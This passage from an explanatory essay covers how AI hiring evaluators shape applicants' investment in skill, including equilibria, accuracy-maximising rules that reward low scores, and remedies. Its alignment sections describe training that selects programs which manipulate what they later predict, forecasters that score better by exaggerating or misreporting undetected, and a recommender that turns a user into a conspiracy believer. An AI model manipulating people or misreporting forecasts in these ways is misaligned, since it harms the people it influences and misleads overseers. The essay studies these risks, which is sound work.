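where ε limits how far the population moves when the model changes by one unit, L limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes, and γ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. Each retraining then changes the model by at most εL/γ times as much as the one before. If that ratio is a half, the distance to the stable model at least halves every round.

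Suppose the model is an estimate of a group's qualification rate and the loss is squared error. L and γ are then equal, so the condition requires the true rate to move by less than one point for every point the estimate moves. The three-score example violates this at the tipping belief, where raising the estimate from 49% to 51% raises investment from 40% to 80%, or 20 points for every point. The condition had to fail somewhere, because it guarantees a single stable model and the example has two.

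The stable model is close to the optimal one when people respond weakly, but the two can differ greatly when people respond strongly, and the optimal one is then harder to find. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that finding it usually requires exploring how the population responds to every possible model, and that step-by-step methods are guaranteed to succeed only if the loss is convex once people's responses are included.

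Small steps can still help if the designer waits for people to respond. Suppose all employers announce that they will accept one in ten people with a B. In the next cohort, 44% invest and the payoff rises from 160 to 169. In a trial on applicants who had already chosen whether to invest, the payoff would fall to 148. The payoff keeps rising as employers accept more people with a B, so they could reach the optimum gradually. But a gain of nine per 1,000 applicants would be easy to miss among ordinary variation.

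### A system that is right about everyone

Suppose a designer cares only about accuracy, so accepting a qualified person and rejecting an unqualified one count equally as successes. In the high equilibrium, the evaluator judges 96% of applicants correctly. Its only mistakes are accepting the unqualified people who score B, who make up 40 of every 1,000 applicants. If the designer instead announces that the system will reject everyone, no one invests and so no one is qualified. Accuracy then rises to 100%, because every rejection is correct.

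This requires *commitment*, because the designer has to fix the rule in advance and stick to it. An evaluator that simply refits its rule to each cohort behaves very differently. For the sake of accuracy, it accepts anyone who is more likely than not to be qualified, which includes people with a B as long as at least 25% of the group is qualified. A group in the low equilibrium is at 40%, so the evaluator accepts B and the group moves to 80%. The qualification rates for each aim are:

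| Aim | Rule refitted to each cohort | Rule fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Profit | 40% or 80%, depending on where the group starts | 80% |
| Accuracy | 80%, once anyone is qualified | 0% |
| Skill | Depends on an arbitrary choice of rule | 80% |

Commitment helps a designer who wants profit, because it leads directly to the high equilibrium, but it makes a designer who wants accuracy dangerous. A designer who wants people to be skilled needs to commit to a rule before they decide whether to invest. Once they have decided, the choice of whom to accept can't change how many are skilled, so this designer has no reason to prefer one rule over another.

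*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes "performative power", a measure of how far a firm can change people's behaviour. A firm with a lot of this power can steer people towards outcomes that are profitable for it. A company that screens job applicants for many employers might be such a firm.

If more than about 4% of the group would take the course without a reward, accepting A and B is more accurate than rejecting everyone. A designer who wants accuracy might do better still by discouraging people from taking the course. Suppose 10% of the group enjoys the course, and taking it is worth 2% of the value of the job to them. Accepting A and B is right 96.4% of the time, and rejecting everyone is right 90% of the time. If the designer instead accepts just over 2.5% of the people with a C and nobody else, becoming qualified lowers a person's chance of getting the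 job by slightly more than two percentage points. This is enough to put off the people who enjoy the course, so no one is qualified and the system is right about 98% of the time.

### When the best rule rewards low scores

Penn and Patty prove a general version of this in *Classification in Equilibrium*. Their designer commits to a rule that sets a probability of acceptance for each score. As in Coate and Loury's model, higher scores are relatively more common among qualified people, and the qualification rate is G(wΔ). The cost of investing can be negative, because some people would invest without a reward. The designer can attach any values to accepting or rejecting a qualified person and to accepting or rejecting an unqualified one. Whatever those values are, the best rule has a single cut-off, even if the designer can accept only a limited share of applicants. But the rule may accept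 people below the cut-off instead of those above it.

Penn (2025) had already proved this for accuracy in *Optimal classification with endogenous behavior*, and her proof shows why complicated rules don't help. Suppose a rule creates a positive incentive gap Δ that is smaller than the largest gap the test allows. Exactly two pass marks, one strict and one lenient, create the same gap and therefore the same number of qualified people. Compared with the original rule, the strict mark lowers the true and false positive rates by the same number of points. It prevents at least as many mistakes as it causes if fewer than half of the people are qualified, and the lenient mark does so if more than half are. One of the two pass marks is therefore always at least as accurate as the original rule. The same argument works in reverse for rules that make the gap negative.

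In Penn and Patty's example, the reward is worth 4. The cost of investing follows a bell curve with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so 16% of people would invest without a reward. Scores follow bell curves centred on 1 for qualified people and 0 for unqualified people, each with a standard deviation of 1. The first two rows below are Penn and Patty's results. The other two follow from the same formulas, where profit is a gain of 1 from each good hire and a loss of 1 from each bad one.

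| Aim | Who is accepted | Invest | Correct decisions | Qualified and accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, if the rule must favour high scores | Scores above −0.26 | 91% | 85% | 82% |
| Accuracy, with any rule allowed | Scores below −1.55 | 7% | 87% | Almost 0% |
| Profit | Scores above −0.06 | 95% | 84% | 81% |
| Skill | Scores above 0.5 | 98% | 69% | 68% |

In this example, the most accurate rule rewards the lowest scores. It wrongly accepts 6% of the population, which cuts the share who invest from 16% to 7%. With a noisy test, people are hardest to classify when half the population is qualified. Classifying them gets easier as that share approaches zero or 100%, and here the share is easier to move toward zero.

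Accuracy rises by only two percentage points, while the share of people who invest in skill falls by 84 points. Penn's earlier paper has a similar example, in which accuracy rises from 78.7% to 80.1% while investment falls from 81% to 13%.

Maximising accuracy separately for each group can also turn a small difference between them into a very large one. Suppose a second group is identical except that its costs average 0.25 instead of 0.5. If both groups faced the pass mark of −0.26, 91% of the first and 97% of the second would invest. But the most accurate rule for the second group is an ordinary pass mark of about −0.4, which is right 89% of the time. A designer who used the most accurate rule for each group would therefore reward high scores in the second group and low scores in the first. As a result, 94% of the second group would invest, compared with 7% of the first.

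An employer is unlikely to announce that it prefers people who fail its test. Penn points out that such a rule could look like arbitrary discrimination to a court. An automated search could still find such a rule if it tried many and compared their accuracy after people had responded to them.

### Aims that rule this out

Penn and Patty also work out which aims can never make it best to reward low scores. The aims discussed so far give these values to the four results:

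| Result | Accuracy | Profit in the three-score example | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept a qualified person | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reject a qualified person | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Accept an unqualified person | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| Reject an unqualified person | 1 | 0 | 0 |

An aim is safe in this sense if it meets three conditions:

- The designer values accepting a qualified person at least as much as accepting an unqualified one.
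- The designer values rejecting a qualified person at least as much as rejecting an unqualified one.
- The designer values accepting a qualified person at least as much as rejecting her, *or* values rejecting an unqualified person at least as much as accepting her.

The theorem's last condition uses "or". Penn and Patty's explanation of the theorem uses "and", which would be stricter, but "or" is enough for the proof. If an aim fails any of the three conditions, rewarding low scores is best for some costs and scores.

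Accuracy fails the second condition because it gives credit for rejecting an unqualified person but none for rejecting a qualified one. A designer who is going to reject someone would therefore rather that person were unqualified. Accuracy equals the profit in the bell-curve example plus the share of the population that is unqualified. Under either aim, the designer accepts a particular applicant if she is more likely than not to be qualified. The aims differ only when the rule affects how many people are qualified, because accuracy then gives the rule extra credit for each person who is unqualified.

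A *precision target* meets all three conditions. Precision is the share of accepted people who are qualified. A designer with a 75% target accepts only applicants who are at least 75% likely to be qualified. Penn and Patty recommend such targets as a modest change that prevents an evaluator from discouraging skill in one group while encouraging it in another.

The employers in the three-score example already have a precision target of 75%, but they can still get stuck in the low equilibrium if they only respond to each cohort. A precision target therefore removes the danger that commitment creates when the evaluator maximises accuracy, but it doesn't replace commitment as a way out of that equilibrium. The target can also be too strict. If a bad hire costs more than 16 times what a good one gains, which means a target above about 94%, even an employer that can commit prefers to accept only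 people with an A, and only 40% of the group invests.

### Aiming for skill directly

*Fair Prediction with Endogenous Behavior* (2020), by Christopher Jung and co-authors, studies a designer who wants as many people as possible to behave well. As Penn describes the result, the best pass mark is where the score curves for qualified and unqualified people cross, so that people pass if their score is more common among the qualified. This makes the incentive gap as large as the test allows. It means accepting A and B in the three-score example and setting a pass mark of 0.5 in the bell-curve example.

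This pass mark doesn't depend on how many people are qualified or how much effort or money they need to become qualified. The designer only needs to know how scores vary with skill. A low opinion of a group therefore doesn't change the standard its members face, so it can't become true by discouraging them from qualifying.

If scores mean the same thing in two groups, both therefore face the same true and false positive rates, even if becoming skilled is harder for one of them. In the bell-curve example, these rates are 69% and 31% in both groups, although the cost of becoming skilled averages 0.5 in one and 0.25 in the other. The designer's own aim produces these equal error rates, so a fairness rule that requires them, as many do, would not leave the designer worse off. If scores mean different things in the two groups, the curves cross at different points and the error rates can differ.

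Equal error rates don't guarantee equal behaviour. In the three-score example, if one group's costs were spread between 0 and 1.25 instead of 0 and 1, accepting A and B would lead 64% of that group to invest, compared with 80% of the other group. Closing the gap would require a change outside the test, such as the group-specific rewards that Penn and Patty propose in their work on adjusting the stakes.

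Patty and Penn (2025), in *Accuracy Is (Generically) Bad For Compliance*, prove that the same rule almost never produces both the most accurate decisions and the most investment. Investment peaks when the pass mark is where the two score curves cross, so moving the mark slightly from there has almost no effect on investment. A score at that point is equally common among qualified and unqualified people. If more than half of the population is qualified, most people at the margin are therefore qualified too, and a lower pass mark is more accurate, while a higher one is more accurate if less than half is qualified. The two aims can agree only if exactly half of the population invests. In the three-score example, the best rule for skill is also the most accurate of those that favour high scores, but only because, with just three possible scores, the pass mark can't be adjusted slightly.

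Maximising skill can be wasteful. In the bell-curve example, 98% of people invest, yet the evaluator rejects almost a third of them. Compared with the profit-maximising rule, three more people in every 100 become skilled, but the share of the population that is both skilled and accepted falls from 81% to 68%. Some employers might accept this trade for a skill that benefits society whether or not they hire the person who has it. It makes little sense for most jobs, because the skill is valuable mainly when someone uses it at work.

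### Rules for people who cheat

Penn and Patty extend their model to include imitation, which they call cheating and which costs a person a fixed fraction of what investing would. In this version, if scores follow a bell curve or some related distributions, the best rule has one or two cut-offs. With two, the evaluator may accept only people who score between them or only people who score outside them.

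In one of Penn and Patty's examples, cheating costs 40% as much as investing and produces scores nearly as high. Half the population would invest without a reward. With the most accurate single pass mark, 65% of people invest, the other 35% cheat, and the evaluator is right 61% of the time. An alternative rule rejects only middling scores, from about zero to 1.28, and accepts both the lowest and the highest. This gives someone who does nothing a fair chance of acceptance, so there is less to gain by cheating. The share who cheat falls to 21%, investment falls slightly to 63%, and accuracy rises to 62%. A pass mark combined with a lottery can also deter cheating, but less efficiently.

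A designer who seeks accuracy may encourage cheating. In another example, the best single cut-off rewards low scores and leads 6.5% of people to invest and almost no one to cheat. Accepting only scores between 0.85 and 1.08 raises accuracy from 87% to 88%. Investment stays at 6.5%, but 18% of people now cheat. The cheating does little harm to accuracy, since most cheats still fail and rejecting them counts as a correct decision.

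Penn and Patty found these two-cut rules by numerical search, so better ones may exist. Accuracy differs by only about one point, probably too little to justify such strange rules in practice. The examples are more useful as a warning that a system can become slightly more accurate by changing how people behave, in either direction, without judging them any better.

### How the aim affects what the model learns

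Even when a designer has chosen the right aim, building it directly into a model's training can backfire. Developers often do this with a weighted loss function, which penalises one kind of mistake more heavily than another. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) tested this practice on a neural network that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays, with missed cases weighted 99 times as heavily as false alarms to reflect their greater harm.

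Autor and colleagues trained the network in two ways. One version used the weighted loss from the start. The other used an ordinary loss, and they applied the weights to its predictions afterwards. They scored both versions by the weighted loss, and the one trained without the weights did better in all five runs and at every stage of training. They found the same result in a standard image-recognition task with a different type of network.

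Their explanation is that a model has to learn how likely each case is and choose what to report, and the weights can help with the choice while harming the learning. Under the log loss, a common loss function, a 99-to-1 weighting makes it best to report 92% for a patient whose real chance of pneumonia is 10%, and 99% for a patient whose real chance is 50%. Because the two reports are so close, learning to tell these patients apart reduces the loss much less, relative to the size of the weights, than it would under an unweighted loss. Training therefore does less to teach the model the difference.

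For the employer in the three-score example, this suggests training a model with an unweighted loss to estimate each applicant's probability of being qualified, then applying the 75% standard. Weighted losses have improved results on some benchmarks, so a developer would have to compare the two methods on its own task.

Unlike the X-rays in this study, applicants may change in response to the model. If weighting makes a model worse at telling qualified people from unqualified ones, it can narrow the incentive gap and lead fewer people to invest. A technical choice about how to train the model could then reduce skill even if the employer's aim, the applicants' costs and the test stayed the same. Autor and colleagues did not examine that possibility.

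### What the designer has to know

To find the most accurate or most profitable rule, a designer needs to know how the cost of becoming skilled varies across the population. A modest error in estimating it can reverse the rule. In the bell-curve example, the most accurate rule rewards low scores if costs average 0.5 and high scores if they average 0.25. Employers rarely have direct evidence of these costs and would have to infer them from how people responded to earlier rules. Jung and co-authors' pass mark requires much less information, since it depends only on how scores vary with skill.

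The theory also assumes that people know the rule and respond to it rationally. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021) argues that this assumption makes solutions brittle in a related setting, where people change their features to get a better decision. If everyone is perfectly informed and rational, a tiny change in the rule can make behaviour jump suddenly, which researchers often do not observe in practice. If even a small fraction of people behave otherwise, the desirable stable points predicted by the standard theory no longer exist. The three-score example is less fragile, because costs vary from person to person and both equilibria can survive when some people don't know the rule.

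The response is also difficult to measure, because an error in one round's model changes the population that the next round's model learns from. Gao and colleagues found in experiments that conventional margins of error can miss the stable model far more often than they should, and that repeated retraining does not fix this unless the calculation allows for errors from earlier rounds. An employer checking whether a group had really settled at 40% would have to allow for those errors.

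Commitment may be the hardest assumption to satisfy, and Patty and Penn acknowledge that it is often unrealistic. In the bell-curve example, the rule that maximises skill rejects a person who scores 0, although she is 97% likely to be qualified. The rule that rewards low scores rejects the people most likely to be qualified. An employer would be tempted to abandon either rule as soon as the applications arrived, and automatic retraining would change the rule without anyone deciding to. Accepting A and B in the three-score example creates no such temptation once 80% of the group invests, because it is then also the most profitable rule.

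## Should an aligned evaluator count its effect on people

Once designers have chosen an aim, they must still decide whether the evaluator's own objective should include its effect on people. This is a problem of *alignment*, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, and either choice can go wrong. If the objective leaves out the evaluator's influence, the evaluator can settle on a low estimate of a group, and its own rule then keeps that estimate true. If the objective rewards the results of that influence, training favours any way of changing people that raises the score, as with the accuracy-maximising rules that discourage people from becoming skilled. Banning influence altogether isn't an option either, because influence is sometimes the whole purpose of a prediction, as in Fybish and Susnjak's example of predicting an illness in order to prevent it.

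### Three designs for one group

Suppose a group is in the low equilibrium of the three-score example. A designer could have the evaluator judge the population as it is, count the skill and welfare that result from its rule, or count them only within limits. The table shows where the group ends up under several versions of these designs. Its payoff totals assume that the job is worth as much to an applicant as a good hire is to the employer.

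| Objective | Final rule | Invest | Invest but get no job | Employer's payoff | Applicants' payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best decisions for the population as found | Accept A | 400 | 240 | 160 | 80 |
| Applicants' welfare only | Accept everyone | 0 | 0 | −3,000 | 1,000 |
| Applicants' and employer's welfare | Accept A and B | 800 | 0 | 680 | 520 |
| The same, but the designer may mislead applicants | Accept A and B | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 500 |
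| Best decisions for the population as found, with Δ at least 0.6 | Accept A and B | 800 | 0 | 680 | 520 |

(All figures are per 1,000 applicants.)

An evaluator that takes the population as it is needs only records of how scores relate to skill among current applicants. It counts only the employer's payoff. The applicants' total of 80 is divided very unevenly. The 160 people who get the job gain an average of 0.8 each, while another 240 lose an average of 0.2 each by becoming qualified without getting the job, and a system that counted only skill would treat those 240 as successes.

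Counting an evaluator's effect on people takes much more information than ignoring it, because the designer has to know what investing costs people, what the job is worth to them and how they will respond to each rule. A trial may not provide this information. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) studies how well findings from a sample carry over to a population when predictions change both. In the worst case, the people in the sample do what the system predicted and the wider population does the opposite. The paper finds a basic trade-off between changing the world with predictions and learning from the world.

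The designer must also decide whose welfare counts. If only applicants count, the best rule is to accept everyone, which gives them all a job and leaves nobody qualified. If the employer counts too, accepting A and B is best unless the designer gives applicants nearly eight times as much weight as the employer. A fuller count might include customers or, when places are limited, people who lose a place to a newly qualified applicant.

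Deception can raise even the right welfare total. Suppose the designer tells applicants that the system never accepts an unqualified person, when it actually accepts 20% of them. People then think investing raises their chance of a job by 100 percentage points instead of 80, so everyone invests. The employer's payoff rises from 680 to 1,000, while the applicants' total falls from 520 to 500, because the people with the highest costs would have done better not to invest. The overall total still rises, and nobody discovers the deception because every applicant is now qualified.

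Banning the evaluator from counting gains that come from changing people's beliefs would prevent this. But a group can leave the low equilibrium only if applicants come to believe that employers will accept B, so a ban that covers true beliefs as well as false ones would keep the group at 40%. A better version would score each rule by how people would respond if they knew their real chances. The evaluator would then gain nothing from the false claim, and the effect of an honest announcement would still count.

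Another limit is to require a minimum incentive gap, Δ, for every group. If Δ must be at least 0.6, the employer has to accept half of the people with a B. This lowers its payoff from 160 to 100 if the first applicants have already decided whether to invest, but 60% of the next cohort invests. That share is above the tipping belief, so the employer then chooses to accept everyone with a B, and the group's investment rate rises to 80%. Any minimum between 0.5 and 0.8 has this effect, but a minimum of 0.45 would leave the rate at 45%.

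The employer can't meet this requirement by accepting people with a C, because that would narrow the gap. A minimum gap also helps when every group is in the low equilibrium, where a rule that only requires equal treatment would change nothing. If imitation takes no effort, no acceptance rule based on the existing test can reach 0.6, so the employer has to find a better test. The main difficulty is measuring how often the system rejects qualified people, which a regulator might do by having people of known skill take the test. The regulator would also have to decide that the skill was worth encouraging, since a minimum gap can just as easily lead people to pay for a useless credential.

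### Hidden incentives to change people

Early alignment researchers mostly looked for the right goal to give an AI system and assumed that people's preferences were fixed. One proposal was to build an "oracle", which would make predictions but take no other action. But a prediction can change what happens, so researchers began to ask when training would reward a system for changing the people it made predictions about.

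Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, showed that changing the training method can be enough to make programs influence what they will later have to predict. In one of their tests, a program repeatedly predicts two numbers that average zero, so it should predict zero for both. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying in the next round and becomes easy to predict. With ordinary training, programs almost always behaved as intended. Many did not when the researchers trained a population of them and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. Programs that made their later predictions easier scored better, so the method copied them.

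The same method had a similar effect in a simulated news service, where it improved predictions of what users would click but also made their interests change faster. Krueger and colleagues tried moving each program between copies of the environment so that it wouldn't benefit from the changes it had caused. This worked well in the simple tests but not in the news simulation.

If a company tried many versions of a screening model in separate labour markets and kept the most accurate one, it would be selecting in much the same way, and could end up with one of the rules that discourage skill. The simulations show that this is possible, not that it has happened in hiring.

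Krueger and colleagues don't consider all such influence bad. A collision warning, for example, should change what drivers do. They also distinguish between giving a system no reason to change people and giving it a reason to keep them the same. The second could lead it to resist changes that people make for their own good reasons.

### Leaving some effects out of the objective

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes leaving some effects out of the objective. The designer marks part of the world, such as political beliefs, as "delicate", meaning that its value is hard to specify and that deliberate influence on it could easily do harm. The system then chooses its actions as if the delicate part would follow some baseline course whatever the system does.

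In one example, an agent can take a long path to an ice cream for a reward of 1, or push a person into a river and take a shorter path for a reward of 10. An ordinary agent pushes the person. The modified agent values the short path as if the person were still blocking it, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path. If the person falls in by accident, the modified agent takes the short path.

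In hiring, the designer's choice of baseline determines the equilibrium. Suppose the designer marks people's investment as delicate and uses the current rate of 40% as the baseline. At that rate, accepting only A is more profitable, so the evaluator chooses the strict rule. It has no incentive to manipulate anyone, but it keeps the group in the low equilibrium. If the designer instead uses the rate expected under a trusted policy of accepting A and B, the evaluator assumes that 80% invest and accepts B as well.

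Farquhar and colleagues explain that their method is safe only if unintended side effects are unlikely to do harm. The low equilibrium violates this condition, because the strict rule discourages people even when nothing in the objective rewards discouraging them. Farquhar and colleagues found a similar limitation in the simulated news service. Their objectives slowed the change in users' interests with little loss of accuracy, but interests shifted even when the recommendations were random.

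The method also needs an estimate of what would have happened under the baseline. Experiments alone can provide this only for effects one step ahead, so for later effects the designer has to rely on a simulation or extra assumptions. For hiring, the designer would need a good model of how people decide whether to train.

### Rewarding forecasts that change the outcome

An evaluator can influence people even if it only makes forecasts and employers make the decisions. Developers usually train forecasting systems with a *proper scoring rule*, such as squared error, under which a forecaster scores best on average by reporting its true estimate. This guarantee assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, showed that without this assumption, proper scoring rules can reward forecasters for manipulating the world. He also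 constructed a simple class of rules that avoids the problem in a model with audits.

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) examined how far the best-scoring forecast can be from the truth. Suppose the share of a group that invests is 30% plus half of whatever the system forecasts. Only a forecast of 60% would come true, and its expected squared error for each person is 0.24. If the system forecasts 100% instead, 80% invest and the expected squared error falls to 0.20. Exaggerating improves the score because people are easier to predict when more of them do the same thing.

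Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a scoring rule can make the best forecast almost honest when there are two possible outcomes, such as qualified or unqualified. But the rule has to penalize errors vastly more at some probabilities than at others, which makes it impractical. With three or more outcomes, no scoring rule can guarantee this degree of honesty.

Honesty doesn't determine which equilibrium the forecaster favours, either. In the three-score example, employers who trust a forecast of 40% or 80% will make it come true. The expected squared error is lower at 80% (0.16) than at 40% (0.24). If the job were worth 0.7 instead of 1, the two equilibria would be 28% and 56%, with expected errors of 0.20 and 0.25. A system trained to minimise squared error while accounting for its own influence would then forecast 28%. The forecast would be honest and correct but keep the group at half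 the investment it could have had.

Repeated retraining avoids this preference because it fits each forecast to the population that the previous forecast produced. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that this results in an honest forecast, but which one depends on where the process started.

Another approach is to forecast what would happen under each rule the employer might choose. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) shows that such forecasts have a correct answer if the forecast affects the outcome only through the employer's choice. Here the correct answer is that 40% would invest if employers accept only A, and 80% if they also accept B. An employer with both numbers can see that the group's current rate would change with the rule.

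The forecaster may still gain by misreporting. It could understate the result of accepting B, so that employers choose the strict rule and nobody finds out the forecast was wrong. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules can't generally prevent such problems, and offer two solutions. One links the forecaster's score to the decision-maker's payoff, so the forecaster takes on whatever aims the decision-maker has. The other scores only the difference between the forecast and the distribution of outcomes that follows it. Forecasts of 40% and 80% would then score equally well, so the forecaster would have no reason to prefer either.

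### Changing skills and changing values

A person who completes a course can usually judge whether it was worth taking by the standards she had before it. If an AI system changes what she values, those standards change too. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) ask which of a person's changing preferences an AI system should then try to satisfy.

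In one of their examples, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He hates the first one and rates it −100 points, but it changes his preferences, and he rates each later one +100. A system that adds up his ratings as he gives them will turn him into a conspiracy theorist if it plans at least three steps ahead. Judging everything by his initial preferences would protect him here, but if he already believed in conspiracies, it could prevent him from ever changing his mind. Using his final preferences instead would give the system even more freedom to manipulate him.

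Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find that each either allows unwanted influence or is too cautious. The most cautious permits only policies that are at least as good as having no AI system, according to every set of preferences the person could come to have. When those preferences conflict, doing nothing may be the only option left. Carroll and colleagues don't want to prevent all influence, since the purpose of an educational assistant is to teach people.

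A change in skill can pass even this cautious test. When a group moves from the low equilibrium to the high one, people want the same things as before, and everyone's expected payoff rises by at least 0.2. Suppose instead that the evaluator's feedback raises the value people place on the job from 1 to 1.25, which is enough to get everyone to invest. Investing is then worthwhile for everyone by their new values, but by their old values it was a mistake for the fifth of the group with the highest costs.

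The same people invested by mistake when the designer misled applicants, but learning the real acceptance rates would show them that. If their values have changed, they can know all the facts and still approve, so a satisfaction survey wouldn't reveal a problem.

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) treats alignment as a set of limits on how an AI system may change people's preferences. Its model tracks the world, a person's beliefs and her preferences separately. One limit restricts how much conflict the system may create between her immediate wants and her longer-term commitments. Another requires that she mostly approve of what happened, looking back at the end. This second limit would not rule out the example of the more highly valued job, because everyone would approve afterwards. Kanwal and Tran also want protection against manipulation and false beliefs, and that protection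 would have to rule it out instead. Somebody must still choose how much change each limit allows.

Skills and values often change together. Someone who trains as a data analyst may come to care more about careful reasoning, and she may be glad of it. A designer can more easily defend encouraging her to train than trying to change her values, because she can decide whether to train by the standards she already has.

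### Targets that move

The employer's standard can also change. Suppose employers get used to an AI system's scores and begin to treat anyone with an A or a B as qualified. In the low equilibrium, the recorded qualification rate would rise from 40% to 52% without anyone becoming better at the job. An evaluator that matched the new standard perfectly would appear more accurate, even though its own scores had led employers to adopt that standard.

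Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, calls this kind of change "performative target shift", in which an AI system influences the preferences and values that people later use to judge it. He argues that people should assess alignment against a target chosen in advance, because otherwise they can describe almost any harmful result as misalignment after the fact. Before seeing how a hiring system scores applicants, the employer would have to define the work that a qualified person can do. Großmann accepts that narrow, well-specified goals can be achieved under restricted conditions. His claim that alignment has no general solution applies to systems used in open-ended conditions, so it doesn't rule out a workable standard for one job.

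A fixed target can become outdated, however. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model people whose values adapt to changing conditions while a personal AI assistant pulls them back towards their past values. If conditions change at a constant speed v, a person's values lag behind by

v × (α + λ) / (λ × w),

where α is the strength of the assistant's pull, λ is how quickly it updates its picture of the person, and w is how quickly the person learns from experience. With the paper's default settings (α = 0.1, λ = 0.1 and w = 0.05), people are 40 time steps behind, compared with 20 if the assistant has no influence. Raising α to 0.5 increases the lag to 120 steps. If the assistant updates five times as fast as in the default case, the lag falls to 24.

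Tomašev and colleagues conclude that alignment should adapt as people change. Their model makes this conclusion likely because it assumes that each situation has a best set of values, which people gradually learn unless something holds them back. They acknowledge that what they call "alignment strength" is the assistant's influence over the user. An evaluator that quickly adopts whatever employers currently reward could also reinforce a change it caused, a risk their model doesn't capture.

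### Who should decide

These difficulties support the view that such choices shouldn't be part of the model's objective. Employers, regulators and the people being evaluated would decide which skills to encourage and what burdens are acceptable, and the model would only estimate who is qualified. Farquhar and colleagues mention a similar division of roles in law, where judges may have to apply the law as it stands and ignore the political consequences. A company that screens applicants for many employers has no obvious right to decide how a whole population should spend its time and money.

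A model's developer also can't determine its effect on people from the model alone. In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) argue that a deployed system's behaviour depends on the model, the software around it and the setting. They tested three leading models with four sets of instructions. Instructions meant to help users check answers brought one model to the top score for giving that help but had no measurable effect on another. In hiring, the same scores can produce an incentive gap of 0.4 or 0.8, depending on whether the employer accepts B.

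The view has two weaknesses. First, leaving influence out of the objective does not make the system neutral. Wang and colleagues found that post-training greatly increased the weight language models put on education and experience, so developers already affect what skill is worth to applicants, intentionally or not. Second, better information may not help an individual employer, which still earns less if it is the only one to accept B from a group in the low equilibrium.

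The model could reasonably estimate skill and forecast the effects of each available rule, while a regulator with authority over the whole market sets any minimum incentive gap. Applicants pay for the training, so they would need a say in that decision and would need to know the resulting acceptance rates. This arrangement still counts the evaluator's effect on people, but it lets others question the estimates and change the rule. It would not work if the regulator were poorly informed or served only employers.

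Großmann also argues that technical alignment should complement political and institutional measures, not replace them. He finds the proposal to align AI with principles produced by a fair process more plausible than assuming a single correct set of values, but he points out that people would then have to agree on what makes a process fair. In hiring, for example, they would have to decide whether people who were put off applying get a say alongside those who applied.

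*Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a public research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, asks a related question about what to reward when reporting the probability of an event changes that probability. It also calls for ways to steer strategic AI agents towards desirable equilibria. It focuses on how the AI systems themselves behave and does not list the effect of AI evaluation on people's decisions to acquire skills.

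In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) set out questions for economists about AI systems that trade, bargain and work inside firms. They compare alignment to writing a contract, which can never cover every situation, and ask how AI agents should fill the gaps in their instructions and when they should defer to humans. An employer who asks a system to find qualified applicants usually leaves such a gap, because the employer hasn't decided whether the system should also affect how many people become qualified.
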